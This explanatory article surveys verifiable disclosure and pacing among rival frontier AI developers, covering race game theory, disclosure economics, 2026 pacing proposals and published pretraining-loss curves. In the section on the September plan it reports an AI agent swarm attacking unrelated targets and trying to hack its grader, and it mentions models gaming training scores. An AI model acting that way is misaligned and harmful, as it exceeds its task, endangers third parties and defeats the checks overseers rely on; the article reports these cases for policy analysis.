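# Selective Transparency and Verifiable Disclosure Among AI Developers

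## What is selective transparency, and why would rival AI developers want it?

Selective transparency is the practice of showing chosen facts to chosen parties while keeping the rest secret. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, could use it to make their claims and promises believable. A company might show a rival, a regulator or an outside auditor part of its work to support its claim that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, or its promise not to start a larger training run before spring. The disclosure is verifiable if the recipient can check it without trusting the company. Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim about itself the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, and these terms can also be used for companies.

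Full openness, in which a developer publishes its models, data and code, would make its claims much easier to check, but it would also give its trade secrets to competitors and its models to anyone who wanted to misuse them. A leak can be true and even checkable, but the company did not choose to disclose it, and nobody can base a lasting agreement on whatever an insider happens to take. Marketing is harder to distinguish from selective transparency because it also presents chosen facts to chosen people. However, it usually gives readers no way to check those facts, and no rule requires the company to include unfavorable ones.

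A rule about what to disclose matters even when every disclosed fact is true. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, describes two competing labs with private warning systems. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab selects evidence to make the danger look worse, it can undermine trust in shared evidence generally, since the rival may suspect a trick to slow it down. So "selective" should mean that the labs agree on the scope of disclosure beforehand, not that each lab picks which results to share afterwards. A lab that agrees in January to report every failed safety test is more believable in June than one that reports only the failures it finds convenient.

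### The four choices in any scheme

The designers of a selective transparency scheme must decide what the developer discloses, who sees it, how they check it, and what happens if it is false.

AI developers could disclose many kinds of information. An article on the legal and policy site Lawfare proposes that labs test each other's models for dangerous behaviour and tell each other about safety incidents and near misses. A lab could also show how much computing power it uses, or how capable its unreleased models are. The audience could be the public, a government, rival labs, or a single auditor who tells everyone else only whether the company kept its word. A small audience leaks less, but everyone outside it has to trust the people inside. One reader commenting on Transformer's October 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* complained that everybody wants accountability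 and early warning without sensitive information reaching other labs or hostile states, and that this balance is hard to achieve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey from the University of Oxford, calls this difficulty the "transparency-security tradeoff".

Verification is also complicated by what the same survey calls an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. A developer can support "we ran this test" by producing the records, but "we have no other model" is much harder to prove because no amount of records can rule out an undisclosed data centre.

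*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) points out that arms control has no outside authority to force a state to comply. States generally rely on reciprocity, because a state that cheats can expect the others to build the weapon too. Courts and regulators can act against a company that makes false claims, but only if a law or a contract covers the promise.

For example, a developer might promise not to train any model above a certain size before March. It gives an auditor the power records of its data centres. The auditor compares them with the number of chips and tells rivals only whether the developer kept its promise. If the auditor reports that it didn't, the rivals' own promises lapse. This arrangement could still fail if, for instance, the rivals distrust the auditor or the developer has rented chips somewhere the records don't cover.

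### What a developer has to show, and to hide

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. Engineers track its progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Much of a model's skill at working on its own comes from this second stage, as do some bad habits, such as finding ways to get the score without doing the task.

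Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights has stolen the product. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce the weights. Frontier training takes large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and with the same methods, more compute generally produces a more capable model.

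AI developers' commercial secrets lie in their methods, which change over time. A better way of preparing data or designing training tasks lets a developer get more capability out of the same chips, but a rival who learns it can use it at once, and the inventor cannot take it back. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second and that inspectors can count and track chips, whereas insights, data, code and models cost almost nothing to copy. Developers therefore have reason to disclose their compute but keep their algorithms secret. But a developer that reveals both its training compute and the pretraining loss it reached also tells its rivals something about how good its methods are.

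Outsiders must also consider internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. If models do that much of the work, the model that matters most for next year's progress may be one that no customer has used, and a rival's public releases are a poor guide to how fast the rival is progressing.

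### Why each developer hesitates alone

Suppose two developers would both prefer to spend an extra three months on safety before training their next models. If both wait, neither falls behind the other. If only one waits, it may lose customers and staff, and perhaps its say in how the technology develops. Each would therefore wait if it knew the other would. But neither can check what the other is doing, and either could publicly promise to wait without meaning it, so each has to guess. As a result, they can end up racing even though neither wants to and both would have kept their promises.

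Brundage and colleagues describe the same trap between states, which may assume that others are secretly developing a forbidden weapon and so feel pressed to develop it themselves. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that competition drives AI labs to work faster and more recklessly than they would prefer, because the first firm to automate AI research could pull far ahead. The essay proposes transparency about the models that companies use internally. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also argues that competitive pressure raises the risk of a race to the bottom on safety. Felstead proposes joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, but warns that fear of antitrust law may deter the labs.

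All of this assumes that ignorance about rivals keeps developers from slowing down. A company that would race whatever the others did has no use for their assurances, and a company that learns how close its rival is may speed up. Brundage and colleagues argue that the ability to verify claims would not be enough by itself, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments and standards bodies must still align developers' incentives with the public interest.

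### From verifiable claims to pacing

The 2020 report grew out of an April 2019 workshop, and its many authors came from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They complained that AI companies had adopted plenty of ethics principles, but that these were not binding and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. The report draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around an aircraft manufacturer rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

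Brundage and colleagues therefore asked developers for verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than mathematical proof or a check that requires no trust in the developer, since some of the evidence may come from the developer. Their ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. The institutional recommendations include third-party audits and the sharing of AI incidents. The software recommendations include audit trails and research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The hardware recommendations include secure chips and precise measurement of the compute a project uses.

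Most of the report concerns users, regulators and the public, but one of its opening questions is asked from the point of view of a developer who wants to know whether competitors will "follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". The report warns that a lack of verifiable claims could start or worsen a race to the bottom.

That question gradually became central. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and respond to a failed test with a coordinated pause. Its four versions of the scheme range from voluntary pauses, through a shared auditor, to a legal requirement. In 2026, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published on the Substack amodo, described a whole field of verification research, which it dates from the 2020 report. It argued that the two countries could use the field's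 tools to pace automated AI development without naively trusting one another. In this debate, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

The word "pacing" came into wide use in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not call for a change of pace now.

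Senior figures also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination, and that he hoped labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. This common knowledge has some value, because a developer that suspected its rivals' scientists of indifference now has reason to think otherwise. But a signature only shows what the signer wants, not what their company is doing.

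### The September plan and the answers to it

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for a slower pace now. It gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored its performance. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

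The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, a team of outside assessors, continuing access like an employee's, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
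3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei called them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Of the four choices, this step settles who looks and roughly what they look at, but it specifies less about what should happen to a company that fails.

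The global step is much less definite. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead China's. Applying that limit requires knowing the size of the lead, which depends on rivals' secret work.

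The other leading developers answered within nine hours. Berkowitz records that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman's reply included a commitment that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk and Hassabis endorsed only a direction, and none of the three gave a figure for the slowdown. OpenAI had also delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, but a late launch does not show outsiders whether work inside the company slowed down.

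Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said in a post quoted by Berkowitz that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a fair test, but without disclosure outsiders could not tell whether the companies had passed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. That objection bears on who should see the disclosures, because developers who show their work only to one another may build mutual trust without giving the public any more reason to trust them.

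Antitrust law was a further obstacle. Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, but ABC News reported that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Within about a week, four consumers had sued over the alleged slowdown pact. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes their complaint as built from the companies' public statements.

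On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described it more favorably, as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. By then Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei was asking for legislation to cover them, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits on self-improving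 AI, and the pacing of frontier AI.

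## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer or more dangerous?

Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, without first seeing the other's choice. If both slow, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one slows, it gets 0 and the racer gets 3.

Let p be one developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will slow. Slowing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. If p is 0.5, the developer expects 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. Now suppose an auditor reports that the rival has scheduled no large training run before spring, and this raises p to 0.8. Slowing is now worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the developer slows. The disclosure changes the developer's decision by correcting its estimate of the rival, without changing either side's interests.

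Disclosure has no such effect if the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the rival slows, and this is always more than the 4p from slowing. Even a developer certain that its rival will slow prefers to race, because it gets 5 instead of 4. Game theorists call the game with a payoff of 3 an assurance game, or stag hunt, and the game with a payoff of 5 a prisoner's dilemma.

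Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are in. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the first game. They say the assumptions that make superintelligence seem worth racing for also imply that the race could lead to war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for both games. In its "trust" world, coordination is the only barrier to a pause. In its "preemption" world, each side fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe, so both race. The boundary depends partly on how likely the players think a catastrophe is, so evidence of danger could move them from one world to the other, though evidence of a rival's good intentions could not.

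### When a rival can cheat

In the second game, disclosure can still help if it lets one developer respond to the other's cheating. Suppose the two choose afresh every month, value a payoff next month at 90% of the same payoff this month, and race forever once they catch the other racing. Keeping the agreement brings 4 a month. Cheating brings 5 a month until the rival finds out, and 2 a month after that. A developer then gains from cheating only if the rival takes more than ten months to find out. For less patient developers, who value next month's payoff at only 70%, the limit is three months.

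*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies this delay in a model of AI firms. In the model, a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival, and start to produce profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes an agreement on pacing harder to sustain. On this account, disclosure is useful when it promptly reveals work inside the company, because a public release comes too late.

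Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' payoffs. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, according to a passage quoted in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). Each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational, which roughly means that it would stop once it learned that the other had stopped. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by changing alone) ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

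When firms have intermediate trust in each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. A firm that stops first risks that its rival won't follow, so each would rather wait until it sees that the other has stopped. If news is slow, waiting is risky because the danger grows in the meantime. Somewhat faster news reduces this risk, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early. Still faster news restores it. The problem would probably be smaller if both firms stopped on a date fixed in advance, but they would still be tempted to wait for confirmation.

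### Knowing how capable a rival is

The developers discussed so far have wanted to know what a rival will do. They may also learn how capable it is, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that this can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with all values equally likely. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability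 mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by reducing precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium under three information conditions:

- **No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises the chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is that the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and now does so with ε less safety. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.
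- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. Only the gap Δ between the top two now matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1. If the runner-up is level with it, the leader takes no precautions at all.

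For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no reason to think this is a good time to take risks. Private information is usually safer than public information because only weak teams take risks under it, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. Under public information, even a very strong leader cuts corners if a rival is close behind, and close finishes remain fairly common. In the fourth row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, public information is safer than private information.

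Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first condition, since teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A developer that now tests its models every week knows a good deal about its own capability, and no policy could bring the first condition back. The practical choice is therefore between private and public information.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revisits that comparison without the 2013 model's assumption that the highest score always wins. Its model adds luck to a race between two states. With performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52%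 of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

Revealing capabilities now has two opposing effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. States that find they are close cut safety sharply. In less decisive races the first effect is larger, so public information is safer than private. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer below m = 6 and private information is safer above it. Below m = 6, states that know they are level gain too little from cutting safety to do it, while under secrecy a state that knows only its own weakness still gambles.

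Their historical cases follow the same pattern. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that verified disclosure of that gap might have prevented a dangerous build-up. In the opposite case, the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, showed everyone that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so they don't test it, and each has other possible explanations.

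The missile case also shows why a state might refuse to disclose even when openness would be safer. The Soviet Union was bluffing, and an honest count would have exposed its weakness.

This is hard to apply to AI developers because nobody can measure m. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, and high in a well-understood field or near the end of a race. If so, telling close rivals about each other's capabilities becomes riskier as AI research becomes more predictable. Another of their results is relevant to internal deployment. If the eventual loser can also cause a disaster, each side benefits less from its own caution, so both take more risks.

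Neither model covers the disclosure a pacing agreement would need. The teams learn each other's capabilities but cannot agree on a safety level and then check it. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the equilibrium, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave them to future work. The models give a reason for caution about showing close rivals how well a new AI system performs, but much less reason to avoid showing that a promised pause is happening.

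### What a rival's silence reveals

In both race models, outside circumstances determine who knows what, but real developers choose what to show, and others can draw conclusions from what they leave out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result about such inferences in 1981.

Suppose an auditor scores each developer's safeguards from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each developer can publish its certified score or stay silent, and wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. If everyone stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 would do better to publish. The developers still silent would then be those below 50, with an average of 25, so everyone above 25 would have a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Through this process,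 called unraveling, voluntary disclosure reveals almost everything because outsiders read silence as bad news.

The result holds only under favourable conditions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several ways it can fail. One is that disclosure is itself a burden. If publishing a score is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent, because outsiders assume that silent developers score 10 and publishing would leave them with less. Another is that outsiders may not know whether the developer has any evidence. If half of all developers never had an audit, anyone with a score below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. This second failure matters for AI safety tests, since a silent developer may have found something bad or may never have run the test. A rule that every developer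 must run a given test, and must say that it has done so, would make silence about the result much more informative.

Unraveling also assumes that every developer wants outsiders to have a higher estimate of whatever it could disclose. That is plausible for safeguards but doubtful for capability, since a strong developer may want to impress investors without alarming rivals. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games in which the sender does not benefit from the receiver knowing everything. For example, an employer who knew a worker's true costs would pay no more than those costs. In some equilibria the sender ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose. Once a developer can disclose, others can hold its silence against it, so it may have reason to resist even a voluntary scheme.

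### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

Another reason to stay silent is that one inspection may reveal more than the fact in question, a problem familiar from arms control. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries on the brink of war. The first offers to divide a territory but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. The first would gain from attacking the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it attacks neither unless it learns more. Inspectors who measured the army's strength would also see the weak point, so the second country refuses inspection even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little and they fight, even though both had the means to disclose and could have avoided the war.

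DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side adopts a device, such as a computer program, that examines the other side's device before acting. If the other device will also disclose and will keep to the agreed action, both reveal their information and carry out the agreement. Otherwise, the first device reveals nothing and switches to a punishment. In the war example, the strong country opens its bases only to a neighbour already bound not to exploit what it sees. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, rational players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the same condition. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off.

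Withholding information from cheats is important. In earlier proposals, devices disclosed information to everyone and punished those who did not reciprocate, but this left the punisher exposed because the cheat already had the punisher's information.

The proof describes an ideal, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and power of commitment it requires. Each side must show that the program it has handed over controls its behaviour, and reading the program may itself reveal the secret. For AI companies, a contract could play part of the same role. Developer A would show its test results to B only after B had signed a promise to pause under the same conditions, with penalties for breaking it. But B could use the information immediately, and a court may take years to impose the penalties.

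The economist Kenneth Arrow described a related problem in the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer already has it and no longer needs to pay. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a spy selling a list of agents' names, which the buyer cannot check without reading. Developers negotiating a pause would have the same problem if the evidence that made the pause worth signing also explained how to build the next model. Neither could take back what it had shown if the talks failed.

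Schlegel and Sun propose letting the recipient of a secret commit to forgetting it. An AI agent could inspect the secret inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, report whether the deal is worth making, and then have the hardware delete what it saw. They point out that the unraveling argument depends on the assumption that nobody can withdraw a disclosure, so reliable deletion could change who chooses to disclose. The method depends on hardware that attackers have sometimes broken, for instance by studying the timing of its memory use. The agent's report also reveals information, because a rival who hears that the secret is worth pausing for learns that there is something to find.

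### Warnings between rivals

In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two labs have private warning systems that would produce such a message, that something is dangerous enough to stop for. The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". (Hysteresis is a lag between a cause and its effect.) Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it waits for too high a level of risk before acting. To illustrate, suppose both labs would want a joint safety project once the chance of serious harm reached 20%, but neither would start one alone below 60%. A convincing warning that puts the risk at 40% then changes nothing, although both labs would be better off acting.

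Better detectors alone would not free the labs from this trap, because they already believe the warning. An agreement could free them if it set the threshold in advance and bound both labs to act when either reached it. Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing works this way. Similarly, the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a "warning shot" (a disaster too small to threaten humanity's survival) will do little to slow a winner-takes-all race, and may speed it up, unless it leads to rules such as liability that change what the players stand to gain.

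The early-warning model's second result is that trust falls when labs select their most alarming evidence. Some invented numbers show how large the loss can be. Suppose a test raises an alarm half the time if a model is dangerous and a tenth of the time if it is safe, and a rival initially puts the chance of danger at 20%. An alarm from a single test agreed in advance should raise that estimate to 56%. But if the lab can run ten independent tests of this kind and show only one that raised an alarm, the estimate should rise only to about 28%, because a safe model would produce at least one alarm 65% of the time. The alarm is genuine in both cases. Once rivals expect this kind of selection, they will also discount the warnings of a lab that did not select.

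In the model, a warning is most credible when the recipient will soon be able to verify the evidence itself. A lab that exaggerates in March will be found out if its rival can run the same test in April. But a rival that can soon reproduce a dangerous capability is probably also close in capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that close rivals are the most likely to cut safety when they learn where they stand in the race. An auditor who can run the test without passing on the underlying AI model would avoid some of this conflict between credibility and safety.

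A rival may speed up even if it fully believes a safety warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement warned defenders but also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had such a model. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Ding says public records cannot show whether it changed OpenAI's plans.

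In Ding's model, a lab with proof of a hazard can publish a warning that reveals nothing else. Defenders then reduce the risk of an accident. But hazards turn up more often in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that its sender is ahead, which may lead the rival to accelerate to catch up. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often. In one example, 18% of advanced labs with evidence of a hazard publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Warnings still reduce the overall chance of an accident slightly, by 0.024 percentage points. If an outside body pays more for warnings, labs publish more of them, but the rival accelerates after every one and the chance of an accident goes up by 0.077 points.

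Ding then adds a confidential channel to the first version of the example. It reaches fewer defenders, but the rival cannot see it. Some advanced labs switch to it, the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 points. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not from data on real companies, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size. The gain also depends on the reports staying confidential, since a rival that learned of one would have the same reason to accelerate as after a public warning.

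## Which facts about a developer are worth disclosing?

The race models suggest that developers can more safely disclose a promised pause to each other than the performance of a new system. But before promising to slow down, developers must agree on what they are limiting and how to measure it.

A measure is worth disclosing if it meets four criteria. It should track what the parties care about, such as how close AI is to improving itself without human help. It should mean the same thing at every developer. A developer should not be able to change the figure easily without changing what it measures. Disclosing it should also give rivals little help. The number of employees would reveal almost nothing useful to rivals, but it is a poor indicator of progress. A full description of how a company trains its models would be far more informative, but it would reveal the company's main secrets.

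Training compute is fairly easy to compare, but it has become a weaker guide to capability. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article by 机器之心, reported the remark. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have applied to those models, which is one reason developers have looked for a more direct measure of capability.

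### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss as a measure that developers could compare and use as a basis for shared safety standards.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1, about 0.7 if p is one half, and 2.3 if p is one tenth. The average over a long text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that average, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. A loss of 0.90 means a perplexity of about 2.5, and 0.69 means 2. OpenAI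 measured this loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

Pachocki's case rests on the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mainly harness it. If so, loss measures general ability, and it will still do so however much of the research AI has taken over. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's main ways of auditing a model's alignment to work less well by then.

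He therefore proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Later limits would work the same way.

Pachocki admitted that the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He also named four problems with the proposal: loss is hard to compare across labs, it doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

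### What the record shows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). OpenAI's models would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit once models are close to it.

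The cause of the change is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. On this account, a model codenamed Spud combined two years of research in about March 2026, and OpenAI followed it with a few larger training runs on computing power it already had. gw did not claim to be certain of this, only that METR should have considered it. The account fits the earlier part of the graph, where Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models were almost three years apart and the later one was far more capable. A one-time catch-up and a lasting acceleration in research would look the same on the graph so far, but they would call for different policies.

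Some of the graph's shape may also come from how the data was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord worried about this. Mowshowitz doubted it but noted that OpenAI's held-out sample was small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the graph may not correct for that.

Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, did not accelerate when the loss curve bent. Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December to explain this. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example by reasoning step by step, and improving at this can raise test scores while barely changing loss. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from better reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, overall capability could have risen steadily while the loss curve bent.

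### Anthropic's reply

After OpenAI published its figures, Anthropic's silence became conspicuous. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to release their own, even if nobody could compare them across companies at first. Anthropic had recently redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

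On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described this as responding in kind and welcomed work on shared measures. This reciprocal disclosure took twelve days and involved no contract or auditor, but it depended on OpenAI being willing to go first.

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures:

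| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
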